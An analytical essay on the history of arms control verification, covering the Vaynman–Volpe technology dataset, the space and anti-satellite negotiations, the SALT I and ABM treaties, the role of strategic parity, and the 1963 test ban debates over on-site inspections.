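Warheads were hard to count mainly because they sat inside the nose of the missile, where a satellite could not see them, and not because the technology was new. They would have been just as well hidden if work on MIRVs had stopped in 1972. Rapid change did make the launcher limits less valuable, as Wolfsthal noted, but that was a problem with the choice of limit, and both sides could still check compliance with it.

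### A test on 24 technologies

Missiles are only one case, and Vaynman and Volpe test their explanation on many more. They look at two features of a technology.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. They judge it by physical appearance, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. If military and civilian versions look alike, a state needs much closer monitoring to detect cheating.

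The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by how many uses the technology has and how cheap it is to produce more. Integration affects how much an inspector learns by accident. Missile silos were isolated and had their own specialised units, so there was little else to see. An inspector in a shipyard might learn about many kinds of vessel the treaty did not cover. Inspecting a widely used technology can also expose weaknesses in similar weapons, reveal how much a country could produce in wartime, or give away commercial secrets.

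Combining the two features gives four predictions. Vaynman and Volpe check them against 24 technologies. They divide some of these into periods because the technology changed, which makes 29 episodes in total.

| Type of technology | Prediction | Episodes | Examples | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects, with few obstacles to monitoring | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970; spacecraft before 1970 | SALT I; Outer Space Treaty |
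| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Close inspection needed, but states may tolerate it | 6 | Nuclear technology; long-range rockets before 1970 | Inspections of nuclear plants; failure of the 1964 freeze |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Inspections risky, but outside monitoring may be enough | 16 | Warships; aircraft; artillery | Agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Worst prospects, because close inspection is both necessary and risky | 5 | Cyber weapons; spacecraft after 1970; drones after 2006 | Almost no agreements |

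Some agreements allowed only restricted inspections. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for example, inspectors could count incoming weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections of tanks and aircraft but limited when and where they could happen.

The pace of change is separate from the two features, though it can affect both in either direction. Long-range rockets became easier to distinguish as engineers developed them further, while spacecraft became harder.

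### How far to trust the coding

Vaynman and Volpe's list covers technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since about 1760. They compiled it from earlier studies and government inventories, and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Coders defined each technology's boundaries, traced its development, scored each of its features as high or low, and recorded any attempts to limit it.

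The choice of cases does not seem to favour the theory. Vaynman and Volpe leave out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. Most of these would count as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no arms control agreement limits them, so including them would have added many apparent successes for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe exclude them partly because states had little to gain from limiting them.

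The scoring is more open to question. The codebook has no fixed weights for the attributes, so coders had to decide which mattered most in each case. Coders also had to note whether people at the time worried about telling military and civilian uses apart. Such worries often come up in negotiations, so evidence about why a negotiation failed can also influence the score that is supposed to explain the failure. The codebook calls for coders to consider whether defining a technology differently would change the result, but not for a second person to score each case without knowing the outcome.

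The dividing dates also matter. Vaynman and Volpe split both rockets and spacecraft into two periods at 1970, and both episodes in the most favourable group exist only because of that split. The exact year makes little difference to the comparison between 1964 and 1972, but someone who already knew which space negotiations succeeded and which failed might naturally choose a date between them.

A more serious problem is that the theory is compatible with many outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe count agreements without inspections as support in three of the four groups. The Outer Space Treaty did not need inspectors, the naval treaties avoided them to protect secrets, and the Biological Weapons Convention was defective without them. They also count failures as support in two groups. The easiest prediction to disprove is that rivals will not accept effective inspections of a technology that is widely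 used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe found no exceptions, but the group has only five episodes, so this is modest evidence.

The dataset is therefore most useful for showing what to look for in individual cases. Internal documents in which officials discuss these problems are better evidence than the number of cases that fit.

### Weapons in space

Space technology is the hardest case for the plateau claim because the main agreement came while the technology was very young. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and allows only peaceful uses of the Moon. The two superpowers signed it less than ten years after Sputnik, in the middle of their race to the Moon. The treaty has no system for checking what a satellite carries.

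American officials thought they could check for themselves. Early satellites had limited functions, and a weather satellite in a fixed orbit could not easily become a weapon. A satellite's orbit also often revealed its function. Many spy satellites, for example, flew over the poles so that the Earth's rotation brought new territory into view. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that public information about a Soviet satellite's orbit and equipment was usually enough to identify its type.

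Vaynman and Volpe report that officials considered inspecting launches but decided against it, partly because the Soviet Union might have asked to inspect the launches of American spy satellites. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that verification might be difficult, but he still preferred American monitoring to an international inspectorate.

Distinguishability was only part of why the treaty succeeded. The two sides also had so little to gain from cheating that they could accept imperfect monitoring. American officials knew that their monitoring had limits and that countermeasures might hide a bomb in orbit. They accepted the risk because a few such bombs would not upset the strategic balance. Missiles were also a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a warhead. A bomb in orbit would have been useful mainly for frightening people, which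 required them to know it was there.

Verification became harder as space technology developed. During the 1970s both countries built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with other objects in orbit. Such a craft could approach a satellite to repair it or to damage it. Armed forces began to use satellites for navigation and targeting as well as for watching nuclear forces, and businesses started to depend on them too. Inspectors would have had to look more closely at equipment that had become much more sensitive.

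The Carter administration tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. American officials had recognised at an internal meeting in August 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult, because so many other space systems could double as weapons. In the talks, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, then under development. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to prove that it would never attack a satellite. They also suspected that Soviet satellites might contain hidden weapons.

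Poor relations between the superpowers are unlikely to be the only reason the talks failed. The usual explanation is that relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the talks had stalled before then, and in June 1979 the same two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe list another failed negotiation in 1981–82, although their appendix describes only Soviet proposals, including draft treaties at the United Nations, which the United States rejected. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that letting Soviet inspectors near American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk". Further talks failed in 1987–89, even as the two sides worked out detailed inspections for their missiles.

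The 1984 report deserves some suspicion. The Soviet Union had been testing anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s, and the United States carried out its own successful test in 1985. An administration that wanted such a weapon had a reason to stress the difficulties of banning it. Krass's point that arguments about verification are often really about strategy may well apply here. The internal discussions under Carter are more convincing, because his administration officially sought a verifiable ban and its officials still could not see how to check one.

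### What slower change could and couldn't do

The Outer Space Treaty and, to a lesser extent, SALT I contradict the plateau claim, because in both cases rivals accepted limits they could check while the technology was still developing quickly. The anti-satellite talks don't disprove it. Space technology was still changing fast in the 1980s, so their failure is consistent with the claim. The talks do contradict a different assumption, that verification gets easier as a technology gets older.

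Long-range rockets date from the German V-2 of 1944, but they may yet provide another example. China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, which the superpowers used only for missiles. In 2022 Iran tested a satellite rocket that burns solid fuel, which also suits missiles. Vaynman and Volpe say that observers can still tell satellite rockets from missiles, but they warn that this may become harder.

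A weapon that is easy to recognise can still be hard to count. A missile on a mobile launcher is clearly military, but its crew can move it at night, and satellites may lose track of it. Silos were unusually convenient for arms control because they were both recognisable and fixed in place. Slower technological change helps verification when it preserves features like these, but it does little for a weapon that was already hard to see, such as a warhead inside a missile.

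Little in the history suggests that slower technological change made verification possible in any other way, though it could make an agreement easier to write and more durable. The American officials who planned the freeze had trouble deciding how to treat research and new missile defences, and the limits in SALT I lost much of their value as MIRVs spread. Its negotiators dealt with this by making the agreement on offensive weapons interim and committing both sides to keep negotiating a replacement.

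## Did rivals have to be equally strong before they would agree?

The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles when it refused the American freeze proposal in 1964. By the time it signed SALT I in 1972, it had more land-based launchers than the United States. People who believe rivals must be equally strong before they agree think this change explains the agreement better than satellites or silos do.

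| Approximate numbers | United States, 1962 | Soviet Union, 1962 | United States, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 200 | A few dozen | 1,054 | 1,600, including some under construction |
| Nuclear warheads of all ranges | 25,500 | 3,300 | 26,500 | 14,500 |

Strategic parity means rough equality in the long-range nuclear weapons that two states could use against each other's territory. In its strongest form, the balance claim combines parity with shared vulnerability. Before parity, a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind, while equal ceilings would have ended the United States' lead. By about 1970 both problems were less serious. Each country could also destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so extra missiles would have added little safety.

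But the two sides were equal only in a loose sense. The United States still had nearly twice as many warheads and a large lead in bombers, which SALT I did not cover. The agreement also allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missile launchers and the United States up to 710. Negotiators had to weigh advantages in one kind of weapon against disadvantages in another.

### Why the superpowers limited missile defences

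The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty best supports the claim that rivals had to be equally strong before they would agree, because the two rivals agreed to remain vulnerable to each other. It banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could defend only two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each.

One reason to ban missile shields is that they can be most useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and enough interceptors to stop 100. If one launches everything, the other's shield still lets 900 warheads through. But if the attacker aims at the other side's missiles and destroys 900 of them, only 100 are left to retaliate, and the attacker's own shield can stop those.

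In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. Even in calmer times, each would want more missiles to overcome the other's shield, and then more interceptors to stop the other's new missiles. Limiting the shields weakens both incentives.

The treaty allowed some defence of missile silos because a first strike is less attractive when the missiles that would retaliate are protected. A weapon's effect on stability can depend on where it is and what it protects. Maurer notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that some scholars doubt governments can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising ones at all.

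The timing of the treaty limiting missile defences fits the claim that rivals had to be equally strong before they would agree. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept such limits. Kosygin refused while the Soviet Union was still well behind in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later, after it had caught up.

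But by then the United States had also started to build its own missile defence. Trachtenberg argues that the Soviet Union used the treaty to hold back American technology in areas where the Soviets lagged. If so, Soviet leaders signed partly because they expected to fall behind. The dates fit either explanation, and both may be true.

### What else American leaders wanted

Maurer argues that people support arms control for three different purposes, depending on what they think causes wars. Those who blame arms manufacturers and militarist thinking want disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over those states.

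In Maurer's account, the Nixon administration's ABM Treaty served all three purposes. Its supporters could agree on the text while disagreeing about its aim, partly because they had different timescales in mind. Those who wanted disarmament could see the treaty as a first step, while those who wanted an advantage could see it as one move in a longer contest.

Money also gave the United States a reason to agree. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over Safeguard, the American missile defence system, and the vice-president's vote saved it. Because the government might lose Safeguard to budget cuts, it had good reason to trade the system for limits on the Soviet one. The United States finished only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months.

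It is less clear how much arms control saved overall. *Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that under dovish presidents, increases in weapons outside a treaty partly offset cuts in the weapons it covers. The United States also kept modernising its nuclear forces after SALT I, although Nixon was not a dove.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, gives diplomacy a larger role than either savings or stability. Cameron argues that both superpowers used arms control to protect their dominant position from several threats:

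- West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons, which could lead to war over a divided Europe.
- Nuclear weapons might also spread to newly independent states, which could then resist pressure from either superpower or draw both into a regional war.
- Allies and citizens on both sides were growing tired of the costs of the Cold War.

Balance still matters in Cameron's account, partly because of how it affected the superpowers' allies. As the superpowers approached a balance of terror in the 1960s, West European governments became less afraid of a clash between them and more willing to pursue their own policies. This gave the superpowers another reason to cooperate, since both wanted to keep control of their alliances.

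Cameron's main evidence against the stability explanation is what happened after 1972. Thomas Schelling, who had helped develop the theory, complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers while missiles became faster and more accurate, and so better suited to a first strike. This is a strange result if leaders mainly wanted stability, but they may have wanted it and failed to agree on how to limit the new technology. The 1963 test ban is stronger evidence for Cameron, because American and Soviet officials implicitly linked the ban in their exchanges to the safety of West Berlin and to West Germany remaining without nuclear weapons.

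### Agreements between unequal parties

The test ban also came when the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. But by then President Kennedy had realised that even a first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation, so the United States was vulnerable too.

According to Cameron, American officials cited their country's superiority to win support for the ban. McNamara told the Senate that the ban could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the ban still allowed. He also privately assured Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that the West's growing military power had made the ban possible.

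The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is unequal by design. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now and requires every other member to do without them. The five promised only to pursue disarmament negotiations, not to conclude them. Many governments accepted these terms because the balance that mattered to them was with other non-nuclear states, and they would be safer if their neighbours also gave up the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to sign.

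The 10-to-6 ratio between the American and Japanese battleship fleets is a less clear exception to the balance claim. Maurer describes the Washington treaty's limits on ships and fortified bases as an attempt to make defence easier than attack in the Pacific. A smaller Japanese fleet near home might be able to defend itself against a larger American one with no strong bases nearby, so the two could be called roughly equal where it mattered. But defining balance this way makes the claim very hard to disprove, because any government that signs voluntarily presumably thinks it will be safe enough under the terms.

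Victors have often imposed limits on defeated enemies. Sparta had Athens' walls and navy destroyed, Rome disarmed Carthage, and the Treaty of Versailles included intrusive inspections. Supporters of the balance claim can reasonably set these cases aside, since the losers had little choice, but the cases do show that verification doesn't require equality. Imposed limits tend to last only as long as the victor is willing to enforce them, as Germany's rearmament in the 1930s showed.

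### Political upheaval as an opportunity

The balance of power usually changes slowly, so it doesn't easily explain why rivals sign in one year rather than another. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic political upheaval often creates the opportunity to agree. Upheaval in one state makes its rivals less sure whether it would keep an agreement, even if its military strength hasn't changed. Rivals that had relied on informal restraint *hedge* by signing an agreement with light monitoring, while those that had expected to be cheated *take a risk* on one with intensive monitoring.

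In a hypothetical example, a government whose rival complies gains 10 from an informal understanding, 9 from a lightly monitored agreement and 6 from a heavily monitored one, because monitoring costs money and exposes secrets. If the rival cheats, the government loses 14, 9 or 3 respectively, because closer monitoring catches cheating sooner. No deal is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
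|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −4.4 | −1.8 | 0.6 | Heavy monitoring |
| 90% | −11.6 | −7.2 | −2.1 | No deal |

A trusting government hedges when upheaval raises its estimate of the chance that a rival will act in bad faith from 10% to 30%. A suspicious government takes a risk when its estimate falls from 90% to 60%. Neither has changed its mind about how the rival will probably behave, but both are less sure.

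Vaynman tested the theory on a dataset she built, the Adversarial Agreements Dataset. The version in her 2014 doctoral dissertation covers agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. It records the kind of disclosure each agreement requires of states, from self-reporting to inspections.

The book compares pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing. Vaynman measures upheaval by events such as leadership changes, demonstrations, riots and strikes. Her other factors include the balance of power and the costs of monitoring. She uses logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, and related models for the level of monitoring.

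In the dissertation, Vaynman found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. Their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relationship, as the theory predicts.

This evidence is useful, but it can't show that upheaval is usually enough to produce an agreement. Governments change constantly, while states sign fewer than one arms control agreement a year, so most upheavals must pass without one. Riots and elections are also only indirect measures of what foreign officials believed. The theory therefore relies on case studies to show that officials became less certain.

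Vaynman's main case study is the INF Treaty, where the central question is how American officials judged Mikhail Gorbachev's new government. The book also covers three other pairs of adversaries:

- **India and Pakistan.** Relations had improved modestly and both countries had changed governments when they met at Lahore in February 1999. They undertook to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, without inspections. This looks like hedging, but both had also tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which gave them another reason to seek an agreement. Within months they were fighting in Kargil, in Kashmir.
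- **Egypt and Israel.** They had fought a war in 1973. In 1977 food riots broke out in Egypt, and an election in Israel brought the opposition to power. Their 1979 peace treaty limited forces in and around the Sinai peninsula, with outside monitoring. This fits risk-taking, although Egypt also wanted the Sinai back.
- **Iran and the world powers.** After Iran's 2013 election brought in a new president, it agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme under close inspection. It was much weaker than the United States and gained no right to inspect American facilities in return.

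Two of these agreements included intensive monitoring even though the parties were not equally strong in the weapons concerned. The cases are weaker evidence about upheaval, because each government also had strong reasons to want a deal.

Vaynman's theory is compatible with a modest version of the balance claim, in which political change determines when the two sides are willing to seek an agreement but their relative strength may determine which terms they would accept.

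### Does verification need trust?

States often negotiate arms control without trusting each other to comply, though people often describe trust as a precondition. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, distinguish this kind of trust from trust that the other side is serious about negotiating, which helps negotiators. States need to believe that the other side also sees benefits in a deal.

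Close verification is most useful when trust is low. In the example above, heavy monitoring is the best choice if the government thinks its rival will probably cheat, but it would accept lighter monitoring if it trusted its rival more. When a third party inspects, both sides still need some trust in the inspectors, as Iraq's doubts about the UN teams showed.

CNA's *Working with the Adversary*, a study of three attempts at superpower nuclear cooperation between 1955 and 1966, offers some support for this view. The superpowers were far from equal in those years. The study found that cooperation was more likely to develop and last when cheating was hard to hide, leaders took a long view, and neither side thought relative material gains were relevant. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but when cheating is hard to hide, a government can rely on catching violations instead of trusting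 its rival.

### The case against arms control

A more basic objection, which Trachtenberg quotes from the strategist Colin Gray, is that arms control works best when it is needed least. On this view, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France, but the countries with which it might need one, Russia and China, have aims too different from its own. Perkovich recalls in *No Losers* that critics made much the same complaint during the Cold War.

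Egel and Vaynman reply that states have signed agreements both during détente, as with SALT I, and during periods of tension, as with the INF Treaty. The INF example is debatable because superpower relations were already improving by 1987. The 1963 test ban is a better example of an agreement signed during tension, since it came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

Egel and Vaynman also argue that an agreement made while relations are good can become useful once governments no longer trust each other, even if it seemed unnecessary when they signed it. European states agreed to exchange military information at the end of the Cold War, and this framework outlasted good relations with Russia.

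Trachtenberg's argument that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order is harder to answer. But rivals can agree on a narrow limit while disagreeing about almost everything else. The superpowers had opposing aims during the Cold War too, yet they shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

That reply has limits, because by the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to preserve at least one important part of the existing order, the division of Germany. If Russia and China now share no comparable interest with the United States, the Cold War precedent is less relevant. But Trachtenberg infers Russian and Chinese aims largely from official statements and military build-ups, which are good evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence that no shared interest exists.

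Trachtenberg also says that the ABM Treaty failed to achieve what American officials had hoped. They hoped that limiting defences would reduce the Soviet Union's need for offensive missiles, but, by Trachtenberg's account, the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty. There is evidence that officials did have this hope, because the American delegation formally warned during the talks that the United States might have to leave the treaty if the two sides failed to agree on fuller offensive limits within five years.

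The build-up shows that limiting defences was not enough to stop the offensive race, but not that the treaty made the race worse. The United States was also adding warheads to its missiles, and without the treaty each side would have had to worry about the other's defences as well.

Some critics think arms control has done serious harm. In proceedings from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American think tank where Trachtenberg is vice-president, one contributor blames decades of arms control for leaving the United States without enough missile defences or credible short-range nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty did restrict American missile defences, but the United States left it in 2002, so its choices since then are harder to blame on the treaty.

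The critics' other main concern is cheating. The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Egel and Vaynman point out that neither side left the treaty over it, and that the two countries negotiated the INF Treaty before resolving the dispute in 1989. They argue that the damage from cheating depends partly on how other parties respond. This is true when a violation does little to change the military balance, as was probably the case with the radar. A violation that allowed breakout would leave much less time for diplomacy.

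### How much balance mattered

Equal strength helped but was not necessary. Unequal states negotiated some agreements, and stronger states imposed others. Even SALT I set unequal limits. Shared vulnerability seems to have mattered more for the superpowers. Both were already vulnerable in 1963, when they were far from equal in strength, and the ABM Treaty was based on that shared vulnerability.

Rivals may also not recognize how vulnerable they are until a crisis. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that rivals become open to a deal when the consequences of failing to reach one seem bad enough, and that the danger of nuclear war became real to Cold War leaders only with the Cuban missile crisis. He is less sure that other scares, such as the Cold War's false alarms, made governments more willing to negotiate.

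Equality became more important after SALT I, largely for domestic reasons. Equal limits are easy to defend to a sceptical legislature, even when the forces they cover are very different. In 1972 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson urging that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Two years later, at Vladivostok, the two sides agreed on a framework that limited each to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers.

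Equal limits are harder to use with three rivals. *Scientists can save nuclear arms control*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, now counts China as a third major nuclear power alongside the United States and Russia. If each had 1,000 warheads, each would face a combined 2,000 from the other two. Any one of them could demand more than the others to guard against the two acting together, but all three could not have more. They could still all be vulnerable to one another. Mutual vulnerability mattered more than equality for the superpowers, and it may also be easier for three countries to achieve.

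## How was a nuclear test ban agreed when it could not be fully verified?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had spent nearly five years trying to ban underground tests as well, but could not agree on how to check for violations. They left underground tests out of the treaty, and each side could monitor the ban without the other's help.

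John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, but they avoided the verification problem without solving it. The treaty looks like one of the exceptions that people credit to determined leaders, because nuclear weapons were still developing fast and the Soviet Union was far behind.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends out waves that distant seismometers can record. It pushes rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves that squeeze and stretch the rock. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces stronger shear waves that shake the rock from side to side. To tell explosions from earthquakes, analysts compare the two kinds of wave and work out where the event happened and how deep it was.

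Small explosions are much harder to identify. Their waves are faint at distant seismometers, and only one or two stations may record them clearly. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so analysts looking for small explosions have to examine many more natural events. They may therefore detect an event without having enough information to say what it was.

A government could also try to muffle a test by carrying it out in a large underground cavity. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about monitoring AI, Daley (2026) explains that the effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be and what a government would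 risk if its rival found out. A 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang (2026) summarises in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, found that uncertainty about how much a cavity would muffle a test would be a serious difficulty.

### The Geneva talks

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left it unclear who would work at the posts and how an international body would decide whether a suspicious event needed an on-site inspection.

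The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban. American officials did not believe that distant instruments could identify every suspicious event, so they insisted on on-site inspections. The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over these inspections. It later dropped this demand, but new American data then seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. The data turned out to be misleading, but by then the disagreement had deepened.

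By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had a compromise. A treaty would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the parties would suspend for a time. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension, and their leaders might have done so at a summit in Paris that May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended any chance of agreement at the summit.

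Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would also spy. They had some grounds for suspicion, because in 1959 President Eisenhower described inspection as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. This is another example of the transparency–security trade-off, although a visit to the site of a possible earthquake would have revealed much less than a tour of missile bases.

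The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### Three inspections or seven?

American officials originally wanted to inspect one in five of the unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained the numbers in a letter published by the State Department (Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such events a year, which would have meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which would have meant 20. Better instruments then reduced the number of unidentified events, and by late 1962 Dean was asking for eight to ten inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the United States lowered its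 request to seven in February 1963.

Scientists could estimate the number of unidentified events, but they could not establish by measurement that one in five was the right share to inspect. Suppose there are 60 suspicious events in a year and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. The table gives the chance that they visit at least one secret test, depending on how many of the 60 events are tests.

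| Inspections a year | If one event is a test | If five events are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

On these assumptions, seven inspections would have roughly doubled the chance of visiting a secret test. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, therefore went too far in 1963 when it argued that the difference between three and seven could not have "a qualitative significance". But the figures don't show how high the chance needed to be to deter cheating. A 23% risk might deter a government that had little to gain from five secret tests and a lot to lose if its rival exposed them, but not one that badly needed the results. The calculation is also rough. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events, which would have improved their chances of visiting a test site, but they might have found no evidence when they got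 there.

Kennedy's advisers discussed the problem on 18 February 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) reproduces notes by John McCone, the director of the CIA. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would probably be enough to prevent a significant test. McCone disagreed because he believed that the Soviet Union could plan a series of underground tests that the system would miss and that would yield militarily useful results.

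The Soviet figure had no scientific basis either. The Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961. When Khrushchev revived it, he told Kennedy that he still considered inspections unnecessary and was accepting two or three only "for the sake of reaching agreement", according to a note published with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). His deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, had rejected any fixed link between the number of inspections and the number of unidentified events.

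Khrushchev may also have thought he was accepting an American offer. In December 1962 he wrote that Dean had told Kuznetsov the United States might settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and an American aide who was present supported his account. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the two men had spoken informally and without an interpreter.

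The gap was smaller than it appeared in public. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. But they had not agreed on that, or on how many automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union would accept, so a compromise on the number of inspections might not have produced a treaty. Dean also thought three inspections would be worth less in practice than they seemed, because the United States would never want to use its last one and, after the first, would argue endlessly about whether to use another.

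### What Kennedy and Khrushchev did after Cuba

Kennedy and Khrushchev both mentioned arms control in the messages that ended the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. They first tried to agree on inspections and failed. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev eventually accepted. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington that called for an end to the Cold War. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that the Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech.

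When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev said he would no longer allow any inspections. The negotiators turned instead to an American and British draft from August 1962 that left out underground tests. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a clause on withdrawal. The Soviet Union also stopped insisting that the deal include a non-aggression pact. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

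Each side could monitor this treaty without inspectors. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive material, which other countries can collect as it drifts across borders, and produces sound waves that travel long distances. The parties could detect these explosions whatever the bomb's design, so they did not have to wait for warhead technology to stabilize before agreeing to the ban.

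Khrushchev agreed to the ban in 1963 for political reasons, not because monitoring had improved. The United States had raised the idea of a similar ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. His change of position supports the view that leaders mattered.

They also had motives besides fear of another crisis. The Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to join a popular treaty. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would pressure China not to build nuclear weapons.

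Kennedy also had to overcome opposition at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had argued in April that the United States needed an "energetic test program" to stay ahead. They accepted the treaty subject to conditions on future nuclear testing and better American monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. A full ban with only five or six inspections would probably have been much harder to pass, since conservative Republicans had demanded an ironclad system.

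### What the treaty stopped and what it allowed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, but none after the treaty came into force in October 1963. Ending these tests was a considerable gain for public health. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China did not join the treaty, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

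The treaty did much less to slow the development of new weapons. In the month the United States signed it, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the testing era. Most came after 1963, and nearly all of those were underground.

The treaty also prohibited underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the testing country. Both superpowers' tests sometimes leaked radioactive gases and particles across borders. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the superpowers tacitly agreed to keep their disagreements about these leaks secret. They seem to have valued the treaty more than strict compliance with every part of it.

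### Measuring explosions together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is easy to detect and hard to mistake for an earthquake. But the two sides now had to estimate each explosion's size, which is difficult because the same explosion produces stronger seismic waves in some rock than in others. American analysts knew much less about the rock under Soviet test sites than about that in Nevada. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still stalled in the Senate during the Reagan administration, amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

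The two governments tried to resolve the dispute in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The scientists could then compare these measurements with estimates from distant seismometers. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force.

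*The politics of verification* (1993), an article on these negotiations, credits them with changing attitudes about Soviet compliance. The effect of the measurements is hard to separate from that of the general improvement in relations, which had allowed foreign scientists to visit the test sites.

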